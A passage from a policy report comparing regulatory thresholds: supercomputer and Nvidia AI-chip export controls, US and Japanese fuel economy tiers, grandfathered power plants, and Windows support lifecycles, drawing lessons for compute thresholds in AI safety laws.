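| January 2001 | No limit (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The level for civilian buyers in tier 3 stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. Reinsch gave the senators a rule of thumb that chips double in performance every 18 months. At that rate, chips became about five times as fast over that period. Four increases over the next 17 months raised the level to 85,000. Across the five years, the level rose twelvefold and chip performance rose roughly tenfold by the same rule, so the revisions kept up on average. But they were badly spaced, in large part because of politics.

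### The case for tighter controls

After the 1996 change, 17 American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Investigators also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a research institute run by the Chinese military, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

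People who wanted tighter controls said they had predicted this. Senator John Glenn had warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without setting off a test explosion, and fast computers help designers replace tests with simulations. Stephen Bryen, another critic whom Johnston quotes, called the 1993 proposals a "prescription for proliferation". He wanted international review of each government's licenses.

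Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the basis for the 1995 decision. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study described the factors that make a computer hard to track but set only vague cutoffs. For example, its cutoff for the number of units sold ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not estimate what tracking would cost.

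GAO also found few foreign alternatives to American computers. Subsidiaries of US companies dominated overseas sales, the main Japanese and European competitors were under similar controls, and the computers that Russia, China and India could build were limited. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, concluded that if a computer is uncontrollable whenever government and industry don't want to pay for controlling it, the government can make L as high as it likes by doing nothing.

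The other half of the test was even weaker. Officials had asked the Stanford team to assess how countries such as China could use fast computers for weapons, but the team lacked the data and studied American military uses instead. Nobody in the government did the missing assessment before the decision. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in tier 3, well below the level the study called uncontrollable. They told GAO only that they had wanted to be conservative and that nobody had taken minutes.

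The number of licenses for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 of these machines and India 19, all without individual licenses. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risk in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear program most, particularly if a treaty banned testing. A country designing its first simple weapon needed only a personal computer, but India and Pakistan, which had just gathered data from their own tests, could now make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

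Reinsch replied that the market had proved the study right. Companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand rated between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found second-hand machines rated above 2,000 for sale on websites in several countries. He argued that a weapons program would need perhaps five or ten of them, so it did not matter whether China had an industry that could compete with IBM. He added that the weapons in the American arsenal had been developed with computers rated below 1,000, and that skill, test data and manufacturing mattered more than computing power. Controls that made American companies lose their markets would also hurt the Pentagon, which relied on those companies but accounted for less than 10 percent of their business.

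He acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control, and only then what would be dangerous. Even the sale of personal computers harms national security, he said, because people can design nuclear weapons on them, but the government could do little about it.

Reinsch had the better evidence about the trend. Sales in the thousands are difficult to police, and the chips inside the machines were improving on schedule. But GAO's complaint about U was correct, and he did not really answer it. The Energy Department's findings suggest that danger did not begin at any single performance level, since even a personal computer could help a weapons program and faster machines could help more. Without a clear U, the test can show that a level is too low to enforce, but not that it is low enough to protect anyone.

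### The 180-day wait and the six-month reviews

In November 1997, Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases by writing part of the control into law. Exporters had to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. Government staff had to visit every such computer after the sale. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but an increase took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

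If performance doubles every 18 months, it grows by about 26 percent in 180 days. A level that was right on the day of the report would be about a fifth too low when it came into force. The delay was longer the first time the procedure was used, because somebody also had to start it. In August 1998 manufacturers were already making tens of thousands of chips rated at 1,800 MTOPS, and Reinsch showed the senators an IBM chip that would exceed 2,000 by itself. The president did not report to Congress until July 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the controls, stated in its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. Yet the notice requirement stayed at 2,000 until January 23, 2000.

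The compulsory visits used up staff time in the same way. A six-week trip to check 20 computers could cost $30,000 to $40,000, and inspectors had to check even machines the manufacturer had serviced a few weeks before. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer advanced enough to need a license. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait before a higher notice level took effect to 60 days, during which computer performance would grow by about 8 percent.

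On July 1, 1999, the administration had already promised to review the levels every six months. The August 1999 rule forecast that the next review would set a tier 2 level between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS, and the new level the following February was 33,000. Later in 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) explained that it was dropping the separate level for military buyers because that level had been based on a judgment that was no longer true, that machines with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than machines with four. The bureau promised another review by December, and the result came on January 10, 2001.

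These reviews happened close to schedule and gave reasons that outsiders could check, but they were one administration's policy. President Bush's administration raised the tier 3 level once, to 190,000 MTOPS, in March 2002. Reports at the time linked the figure to Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 Itanium chips would have that rating. GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002). McLoughlin and Fergusson (January 2006) list no later increase for complete computers.

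### Replacing the measure

MTOPS rated one machine at the time of sale, a limitation that more frequent reviews could not fix. A buyer could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer, or take a machine rated below 1,000 MTOPS and add processors until it reached 5,000 or 6,000. Goodman and colleagues had pointed out in 1995 that the rating also ignored the speed of communication between computers, on which some military uses depend. In a 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman and Wolcott, joined by Patrick Homer, applied their test again and discussed a proposal to rate each machine at the highest performance its owner could reach by expanding it.

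It is uncertain how much buyers exploited these gaps. GAO asked the agencies in 1998 and got no evidence that a country of concern had illegally expanded an American machine, and computer scientists disagreed about how well clusters worked. Two years later, GAO called controls based on MTOPS "outdated and no longer a valid means for controlling computing technology" (Wagner 2001, *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*). In early 2001, a Pentagon advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also recommended dropping MTOPS. The outgoing Clinton administration said it would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware, but it kept them, partly because the 1997 law required it to.

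MTOPS stayed in use for another five years. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulations use, and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The United States adopted it in 2006. Critics had already objected that such a change would replace one speed rating with another without solving the problem of fast-changing technology.

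By this point there were three delays. The government took two to four years to correct a number that was too low, until regular reviews cut this to months. Congress's waiting period added up to six months to changes in the notice level. Correcting the measure itself took more than ten years after an official study first criticized it.

### AI chips and the products designed to fit

The Commerce Department returned to performance thresholds in October 2022, this time for AI chips sold to China. A year later, its export control bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restated the purpose in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It described advanced chips as critical for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly through their use in AI. The new categories, one for the chips and one for products containing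 them, took effect on October 21, 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*.

A chip fell under the control if it met two conditions at once. Its processing score had to be at least 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600. The link speed was there because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

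The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid them by making a chip that failed one. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in the spring of 2023. Software companies had similarly weakened their encryption in the 1990s to meet export rules.

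| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

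China could still buy the H800 even though its score was more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. Its engineers offset much of the chips' slower communication by having them keep calculating while data was in transit. The export rule allowed the hardware used to train V3, and the training run stayed below the threshold for the upper tier of the EU's AI Act.

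In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. According to the Compute Law Blog, the strictest category includes chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more, and a lower category starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6. The rules took effect on November 17, 2023 and also covered countries other than China, according to Berkeley Lab's staff guidance. The A800 had been legal to export for roughly a year and the H800 for roughly half a year.

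The stricter score covered products that nobody had meant to restrict. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300. The company made a slightly slower version for China that scored just under 4,800. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, told BIS in its comments on the rule that separating data center chips from consumer chips was to some extent intractable.

Nvidia's next data center chip for China was the H20, with a score about 1 percent below 2,400. It does only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as an H100, which makes it a poor choice for training a large model, but its memory is about a fifth faster. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token of an answer, so memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can respond. This made the H20 good at inference. Neither rule covered memory, much as the AI laws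 count training compute and leave out inference compute. In December 2024 BIS restricted fast memory, but only as a separate component, so the memory built into an H20 remained legal.

The government closed this gap in April 2025, about 17 months after the new rules took effect, by telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

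The government also tightened and then loosened its rules in two other cases. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three tiers for AI chips, much like the computer tiers of 1996. It would also have required licenses to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the state laws. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same score as an H100 and faster memory. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case, for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The rules now covered memory speed, but the threshold was high enough for the H200 to qualify, even though it has more than six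 times the H20's processing power.

These thresholds applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country. A developer in Beijing, for example, could train a model in a data center in Southeast Asia without importing anything.

The chip rules are strong evidence that a manufacturer will design its products to stay within a legal limit when access to a large market depends on it, and that it can do so within weeks or months while the regulator needs a year or more to respond. They are weaker evidence about how well revising the rules works, because by 2025 the government was no longer trying consistently to keep capable chips out of China. No metric could have kept the H20 from becoming legal again, because officials had changed their minds about selling it.

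### How AI models differ

Officials can count chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. An inspector can visit a building and see whether a computer is still there, although he may not learn what its owner is doing with it. A model is a file, and once a developer has published its parameters, no one knows how many copies exist. A rule that depended on tracking those copies would fail sooner than the computer controls did. The AI laws mostly avoid this problem by regulating the developer, whom the authorities can usually identify, instead of each copy or user.

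Export controls also differ from AI safety laws in purpose. They are meant to deny a capability to a buyer, so a product designed to meet the limit can still partly serve that purpose. Chinese developers who bought the H800 had slower links between chips than their American competitors, and those who bought the H20 had far less processing power. AI safety laws are meant to make developers examine and protect the models they release. A developer that stays just below 10^26 operations gives up very little capability, as the estimate in the previous section showed, and the law no longer requires it to examine or protect its model. Staying just below the threshold would therefore defeat a safety law more completely than designing chips to the limit defeated the export controls.

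A safety law can set its threshold lower than an export control can. The Commerce Department had to stop controlling a computer once thousands were in circulation, because a license requirement is useless if the buyer can get the machine elsewhere. A duty to test a model before release is still useful when many other companies have equally good models, provided the authorities can enforce it against the developer. How low the threshold can go depends mainly on the cost to smaller companies and how many models regulators have the staff to examine.

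Goodman and colleagues treated the computing power needed for a military use as more or less fixed, so their control level only ever had to rise. But the training compute needed for a given AI ability is falling. This lowers the upper bound, so a threshold meant to keep covering that ability has to come down.

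## Light trucks and old power plants under lighter rules

Nvidia's chips show how quickly one company can design a product to fit under a regulatory threshold. Economists have studied how far a whole market can move into a lighter tier over several decades under two older sets of rules. American fuel economy law has a looser standard for light trucks than for cars, and the Clean Air Act exempts existing power plants from the strict limits on new ones. The concern is that the looser standard leads to more light trucks and the exemption keeps old power plants in use.

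### How light trucks took over the market

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress required carmakers to meet a minimum average fuel economy across the vehicles they sold. It set a target of 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985 for passenger cars and left light trucks to the Department of Transportation, which set a lower standard. In the late 1990s that standard was 20.7 miles per gallon. When the program began, light trucks were mostly pickups and vans, and many owners used them for work.

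The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model since 1975. The table gives percentage shares of production for the American market, from EPA (2026). It leaves out SUVs that count as cars, which made up about a tenth of production in 2024.

| Model year | All light trucks | SUVs that count as trucks | Pickups | Vans and minivans | Sedans and station wagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
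| 1975 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 80.6 |
| 1985 | 24.8 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 5.9 | 74.6 |
| 1995 | 36.5 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 62.0 |
| 2005 | 44.4 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 50.5 |
| 2012 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 55.0 |
| 2024 | 65.7 | almost 50 | about 15 | under 3 | 23.7 |

Pickups and vans have roughly the same share of the market now as in 1975, about a sixth. Nearly all the growth in light trucks' share came from SUVs, which barely existed when Congress passed the law. The agency applies today's definitions to all years, so the trend reflects changes in the vehicles, not in how officials classify them.

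A vehicle qualifies as a light truck if it has an open cargo bed or more room for cargo than for passengers. Vehicles with three rows of seats could also qualify if the seats folded flat or came out easily, according to an S&P Global note on a 2025 proposal to abolish that rule. A vehicle also qualifies if it has enough ground clearance and similar off-road features and either has four-wheel drive or weighs more than 6,000 pounds fully loaded. The two-wheel-drive version of a small SUV is therefore usually a car, and the four-wheel-drive version is a truck. Among SUVs weighing up to about 4,000 pounds, 77 percent counted as trucks in 2024, the highest share since at least 2000.

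Some manufacturers changed designs to qualify as light trucks. In 2004, Danny Hakim reported in the New York Times that Subaru was adjusting its Outback sedan and wagon to meet the definition (*To Avoid Fuel Limits, Subaru Is Turning a Sedan Into a Truck*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the program, now describes this as a general pattern. Its 2025 proposal to revise the standards, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, attributed the near disappearance of the station wagon to separate standards for cars and light trucks. It also said that most vehicles in the truck class cannot realistically drive off road and have extra features only to meet the definition. The agency was arguing for its own rule, and its claim about motives goes beyond what the production figures show.

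If the mix of new vehicle types were the same as in 1975, but each type had its 2024 fuel economy, the average new vehicle would, by a rough calculation, get about 30 miles per gallon instead of 27.2 and use about a tenth less fuel per mile.

### How much of this the rule caused

The looser standard is only one possible reason light trucks became more common. Gasoline became cheaper in the 1980s and stayed cheap through the 1990s, which made large vehicles less expensive to run. Families liked the space and the high seats. Trucks also had legal advantages beyond the looser standard, such as exemption from the federal tax on cars with very poor fuel economy.

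The United States has also charged a 25 percent tariff on imported light trucks since 1964. The tariff protected American manufacturers' profits on pickups and gave them a reason to develop more vehicles from the same parts. But it cannot directly explain the growth in SUVs, because for most of this period customs officials treated SUVs as cars and charged 2.5 percent.

The trucks' share of new vehicles also depends heavily on causes other than the looser standard. Trucks kept that standard between 2005 and 2012, yet their share fell by almost nine percentage points as gasoline rose from about $2.30 to $3.60 a gallon and the economy went through a deep recession. Fuel prices do not explain everything either, since 63 percent of new vehicles were light trucks in 2022, when gasoline cost about $4.

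Paul Godek's *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"* (1997) concluded that the car standards had increased demand for trucks. The National Research Council's *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* (2002) found that the looser standard had given manufacturers a reason to promote minivans and SUVs in place of large cars and station wagons, but that other factors seemed at least as important.

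The rule very probably contributed, but nobody can say with confidence how many of the 46 percentage points it accounts for. The law took effect across the whole country at once, so researchers have no comparable market without it. They have to infer from prices and incomes what would have happened without the law, and the answer depends on their assumptions about buyers' tastes.

### Fifty years of revisions

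Congress and NHTSA were slow to respond. The car standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon from 1990 to 2010, and for six years starting in 1996, Congress barred the Department of Transportation from spending money on changing the standards.

The main reform, which began with the 2011 model year, based each vehicle's target on its footprint, the area between its four wheels, so a manufacturer could no longer meet its target simply by selling smaller cars. Trucks still had easier targets than cars of the same size. NHTSA also moved many small two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car class, but manufacturers could still sell the four-wheel-drive versions as trucks, and these came to dominate.

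The footprint rule created a new incentive to make vehicles larger. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size created from the U.S. footprint-based fuel economy standards*, simulated the choices of manufacturers and buyers. In most of their simulations, average size rose by 2 to 32 percent. The actual increase between 2008 and 2024 was 5.4 percent, near the low end, and part of it came from buyers switching to larger types of vehicle.

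Since 2012 the standard has changed direction with each administration. DieselNet's *USA*, a summary of American vehicle standards, estimates that the 2012 rules would have required about 49 miles per gallon in 2025. In 2020 the first Trump administration relaxed the requirement to about 40 in 2026. In 2022 NHTSA raised the 2026 figure back to about 49, and in 2024 the Biden administration set a goal of 50.4 for 2031. These are laboratory test results, which are higher than the real-world figures above.

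The second Trump administration reversed course again. In July 2025, Congress abolished the fines for missing the fuel economy standard. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its separate greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, effective April 20, according to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). In September, NHTSA lowered the 2031 goal to 34.9 miles per gallon, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

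The September rule also changes which vehicles count as trucks, according to the summary of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). The 2025 proposal would have moved vehicles designed mainly to carry people to the car class from model year 2028. The government is therefore correcting the boundary after half a century, but when the stricter tier requires much less and missing the standard carries no fine.

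### Cars made heavier in Japan

Japan's fuel economy rules provide much cleaner evidence. They also set easier targets for bigger vehicles, but they measured size by weight and changed the target in steps. Under the standard for 2010, the target for a gasoline car was 16 kilometers per liter at weights up to 1,265 kilograms and 13 from 1,266 kilograms. A manufacturer could add a few kilograms to a car just below that step and lower its target by almost a fifth.

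Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the official weights of cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the models at each weight and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the weights near each step. The curve estimates how many models would have been at each weight without the steps, so the number that manufacturers moved is:

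excess at a step = models observed there − models the curve predicts

Many cars clustered just on the heavy side of the steps. Ito and Sallee estimated that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10 percent of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash, so the added weight worked against the purpose of the standard.

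Clustering is good evidence that carmakers designed cars to fit the rule, because other causes are unlikely to produce it. Cheap fuel or a taste for large cars might make the average car heavier, but neither would make 1,270 kilograms much more popular than 1,260. Ito and Sallee could also check their interpretation because Japan replaced its nine weight classes with sixteen narrower ones during the period they studied. The clusters at the old steps disappeared and new ones formed at the new steps.

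However, the method detects only cars that gained enough weight to reach the next step, not buyers who switched from sedans to SUVs. A large share of the market can therefore move to a tier with looser rules without any clustering at the boundary.

### Old power plants and New Source Review

The Clean Air Act of 1970 directed the EPA to set national emission limits for new industrial plants, including power plants. Existing plants were grandfathered under state plans, which usually set much looser limits.

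Congress knew that an owner could use the exemption to rebuild an old plant piece by piece and never officially build a new one. Amendments in 1977 therefore created New Source Review, which requires a permit before a company builds a large source of pollution or makes a "major modification" to an existing one. To get the permit, the owner has to install modern pollution controls. A modification is major if a physical or operational change significantly increases emissions. For sulfur dioxide, the usual threshold is an increase of 40 tons a year. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement do not count as modifications.

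Suppose a utility's coal-fired unit from 1965 is wearing out. A new unit would need a scrubber, a costly system that removes sulfur dioxide from the smoke. Repairing the old unit avoids that expense if the work counts as routine, so repair can be cheaper even if a new unit would burn less coal. The utility also has a reason to avoid improvements that might count as major, including ones that would make the old unit more efficient.

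The word "routine" caused decades of dispute. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities, alleging that they had rebuilt old plants and called the work maintenance. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the matter by exempting replacement work that cost up to 20 percent of the unit's value. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Act applies to "any physical change" that increases emissions.

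Old plants produced a large share of the pollution. GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) compared units that began operating in or before 1978 with newer ones. In 2010 the older units generated 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels but emitted 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide and 64 percent of the nitrogen oxides. Per megawatt-hour, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulfur dioxide as newer units. These figures do not show how much pollution the exemption added, because most older units burned coal while many newer ones burned natural gas, and some of the older units would still have been running under any plausible law.

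Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, compared the age of equipment at 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 with the strictness of the regulation each company faced. They found that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the equipment by a little over three years, but they did not find that the greater age had significantly increased emissions.

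A later study, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012), had similarly mixed results. When the government began to enforce New Source Review more strictly, owners of coal plants at risk of losing their exemption spent less on capital improvements, but the study found no discernible effect on emissions or on the plants' use of fuel and other inputs.

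There is therefore good evidence that the exemption delayed the replacement of old plants and discouraged investment in them, but weaker evidence that these effects made the air dirtier than it would otherwise have been. The exemption may have done more harm directly, because for decades the strict limits did not apply to the plants that emitted most of the sulfur dioxide.

### The case for exempting what already exists

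There are serious arguments for grandfathering. Adding a scrubber to an old plant usually costs more than including one in a new design, and the owner has fewer years to recover the money. If the plant is going to close soon anyway, the scrubber has little time to reduce pollution. New requirements can also be unfair to the owner, who built the plant under the rules of its day and cannot undo the investment.

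The political argument for exempting existing plants may have mattered most. Their owners are organized and know what a new rule will cost them, while many future plants have no owner yet to object. An exemption can reduce opposition enough for a law to pass, and a law that covers only new plants is better than none if the old ones close on schedule.

In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), Robert Stavins argues against applying strict rules only to new plants. Such rules make old plants more valuable, which slows the replacement that the policy depends on. They also raise the cost of cutting pollution, because the cheapest reductions may be at old plants that the rules don't cover. In *Struggling for Air* (2016), Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke trace much of the later conflict over coal plants to the 1970 decision to regulate this way.

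Most arguments for an exemption support a temporary one. A temporary exemption gives owners time to recover their investment and plan for closure, without making an old plant more valuable forever. The 1970 Act had no general deadline after which old power plants had to meet the standards for new ones.

In 1990 Congress found another way to compensate the owners. It capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, old and new, and gave existing plants most of the permits for free. The permits were valuable, but each ton the owners emitted used up one they could have sold. The program began with 110 of the dirtiest plants in 1995 and expanded to nearly all large ones in 2000, thirty years after the original Act.

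### What carries over to AI models

If small AI models gain market share under the new laws, researchers will have difficulty telling how much of the gain the laws caused, because low running costs also attract customers to small models. The same difficulty arises with light trucks, because cheap gasoline also attracted customers to SUVs.

Market share is also a better measure of the problem for trucks than for AI. Every additional mile in an inefficient vehicle burns more fuel, so the harm grows with use. Everyday harm from AI grows with use too, but the risk of catastrophe may not. Carmakers could also get a car classified as a truck, and so into the lighter tier, at little cost by adding folding seats or raising its ground clearance, whereas only AI developers already near the compute threshold can easily get under it.

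The Japanese method could in principle detect developers who stop just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But Ito and Sallee had official weights for a large number of car models, while few developers train AI models with anywhere near 10^26 operations, and those developers often do not publish their compute. An outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could not show that a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations was just under the line. Regulators would have to ask for exact figures, including from developers that say they are below the line. DeepSeek-V3 is too far below the EU threshold to be evidence that a developer stopped just short of it.

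The grandfathering comparison fails mainly because AI developers replace their products much faster. Many coal units run for more than 40 years, and the average car on American roads is over 12 years old, but developers often replace their main models within a year. Many of the older models that have until August 2027 to comply with EU rules may therefore be out of use by then. Companies also have less reason to keep an old model to avoid new duties. A coal unit from 1965 produces the same electricity as a new one, but an old model performs worse than its successor, and customers can switch quickly.

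New Source Review may be more relevant to model updates. The American state laws require a new transparency report after a substantial modification, so a series of small changes could raise the question of how much an owner can replace before the product counts as new, which utilities and the EPA fought over in court. The EU at least sets a numerical threshold for companies that modify other developers' models.

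Fast replacement also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the old version, which it can do with a model on its own servers but not with an open-weight one.

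## Old software and weak encryption that stayed in use

Software is a closer comparison for open-weight models than power plants are, because people can keep running a copy long after its maker has replaced it. Its use is also easier to measure. A computer that connects to a website usually reveals its operating system, and a server reveals which kinds of encryption it accepts. Researchers can therefore count the installed base, meaning all the copies in use at a given time, old and new.

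### Netbooks and Windows XP

Microsoft released Windows Vista in January 2007 to replace Windows XP, which dated from 2001. Vista needed 15 gigabytes of free disk space. That October the Taiwanese company Asus began selling the Eee PC, a small laptop with 4 gigabytes of storage, for about $400. It ran Linux, a free operating system, and it sold well enough that other manufacturers copied it. People came to call these machines netbooks.

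Microsoft first planned to stop supplying XP to computer makers on January 31, 2008, according to techpartner.news, and then moved the date to June 30. In April 2008 it made an exception for what it called ultra-low-cost PCs. Microsoft would allow XP on them until June 30, 2010 or one year after the release of the next version of Windows, whichever came later, according to the announcement copied in Lunarsoft's *Microsoft Announces Extended Availability of Windows XP Home for ULCPCs*. Windows 7 went on sale on October 22, 2009, so netbook makers could install XP until October 2010, nearly 28 months after other manufacturers had to stop.

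According to techpartner.news, a Microsoft spokesperson told the technology news site vnunet that Vista was "easier and more secure" but that XP Home suited ultra-low-cost laptops on performance and cost. Computerworld's *Microsoft extends XP through 2010 for ultra-low-cost laptops* reported that the company had no plans to slim Vista down for them. Buyers of the cheapest computers therefore got the less secure system. If Microsoft had stopped offering XP for these laptops, though, many buyers would have got Linux rather than Vista. Microsoft later cited figures from the market research firm NPD showing that Windows' share of US netbook sales rose from under 10 percent in the first half of 2008 to 96 percent by February 2009.

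The exception worked like a lighter regulatory tier defined by hardware limits. It covered only the Home edition. Trade press reports from May 2008 listed a maximum screen size of 10.2 inches, 1 gigabyte of memory, an 80-gigabyte disk and a single-core processor. Manufacturers that kept to the limits paid $26 to $32 a copy, much less than for Vista. Microsoft extended the offer to cheap desktop computers in June, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Just Can't Kill XP* (2008), and later relaxed the limits on screens and disks. For the next two years most netbooks had exactly 1 gigabyte of memory. The license was probably one reason, since a manufacturer that added a second gigabyte could have lost its discount, but the extra memory also cost money.

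The research firm DisplaySearch estimated that manufacturers shipped about 16 million netbooks in 2008 and 33 million in 2009, when netbooks made up roughly a fifth of all portable computers. Another firm, Gartner, put the 2008 figure at 11.7 million.

### XP after its support ended

Microsoft stopped issuing regular security updates for Windows XP on April 8, 2014. The month before, the web analytics company Net Applications still found XP on 27.7 percent of desktop computers. Its competitor StatCounter, which samples different websites, put the share at a little under a fifth.

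The exception for cheap hardware extended XP's sales by more than two years, but netbooks account for little of XP's continued use. Even if every netbook shipped in 2008 and 2009 had run XP and still worked in 2014, they would have made up about 49 million, or 3 percent, of the roughly 1.5 billion Windows computers then in use. Most XP machines were ordinary PCs that their owners had never upgraded, often because a company depended on a program written for XP.

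Microsoft continued to issue some fixes for Windows XP after support ended. On May 1, 2014, three weeks after the deadline, it fixed a serious flaw in Internet Explorer for XP users. It issued free emergency patches for XP again in May 2017 and May 2019. Large customers could also buy private support, and the British government paid about £5.5 million for a year of it. The emergency patches protected other people as well as XP users, because an infected computer can attack others, but they also gave owners some reason to think that Microsoft would release more.

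Windows XP's share of desktop use had fallen to 3.36 percent by January 2018, according to StatCounter figures in NDTV's *Windows 10 Finally More Popular Than Windows 7 Worldwide*, and to 0.05 percent by September 2026.

### Which computers WannaCry infected

The emergency patch of 2017 was a response to WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself between computers. It appeared on May 12 and reportedly infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries within a day, according to *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Many news stories blamed Windows XP. XP had the flaw that WannaCry used, and Microsoft had fixed it there only for customers paying for private support.

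Of the WannaCry attacks that the security company Kaspersky's software logged and blocked, 98.4 percent were on Windows 7, Computerworld reported. Fewer than one in a thousand were on XP, according to BizTech's *Kaspersky* (2017). Windows 7 was the most popular version at the time, but it ran on only 48.5 percent of desktops (TechRadar's *WannaCry hit Windows 7 systems hardest, new research shows*), so popularity alone does not explain its share of the attacks. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, said that WannaCry did not support XP. The few infected XP machines had probably belonged to researchers who were testing it.

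Kaspersky could see only computers that ran its own software. BitSight, which rates companies' security, put Windows 7's share of infections at 67 percent, according to Ars Technica. The two figures differ widely, but Windows 7 had the largest share of infections in both.

Microsoft still supported Windows 7, and in March 2017, two months before the attack, it had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Most of the infected machines did not have the fix installed. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and that most of the infected devices in the health service ran Windows 7 without the patch. A support period therefore protects people only if the updates reach their machines. Windows XP users had no fix at all, and they escaped largely because WannaCry did not work on XP.

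### Windows 10 after its deadline

The current case is Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended regular support on October 14, 2025. Its successor, Windows 11, requires a security chip that many older PCs lack and, with few exceptions, a processor from about 2018 or later. In the summer before the deadline, the software company ControlUp estimated that 13 percent of business PCs and a quarter of consumer PCs could not meet the requirements, according to Particle's *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*.

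The table gives StatCounter's percentage shares of desktop Windows use. The first two rows come from heise online's *WIndows 10* and Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. The rows for August and September 2026 come from WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026). The last row comes from 十三号胡同's *Windows 11全球桌面份额达74.20%创历史新高，全面主导操作系统生态* (2026), which does not name the counting service but continues the same series.

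| Month | Windows 10 | Windows 11 |
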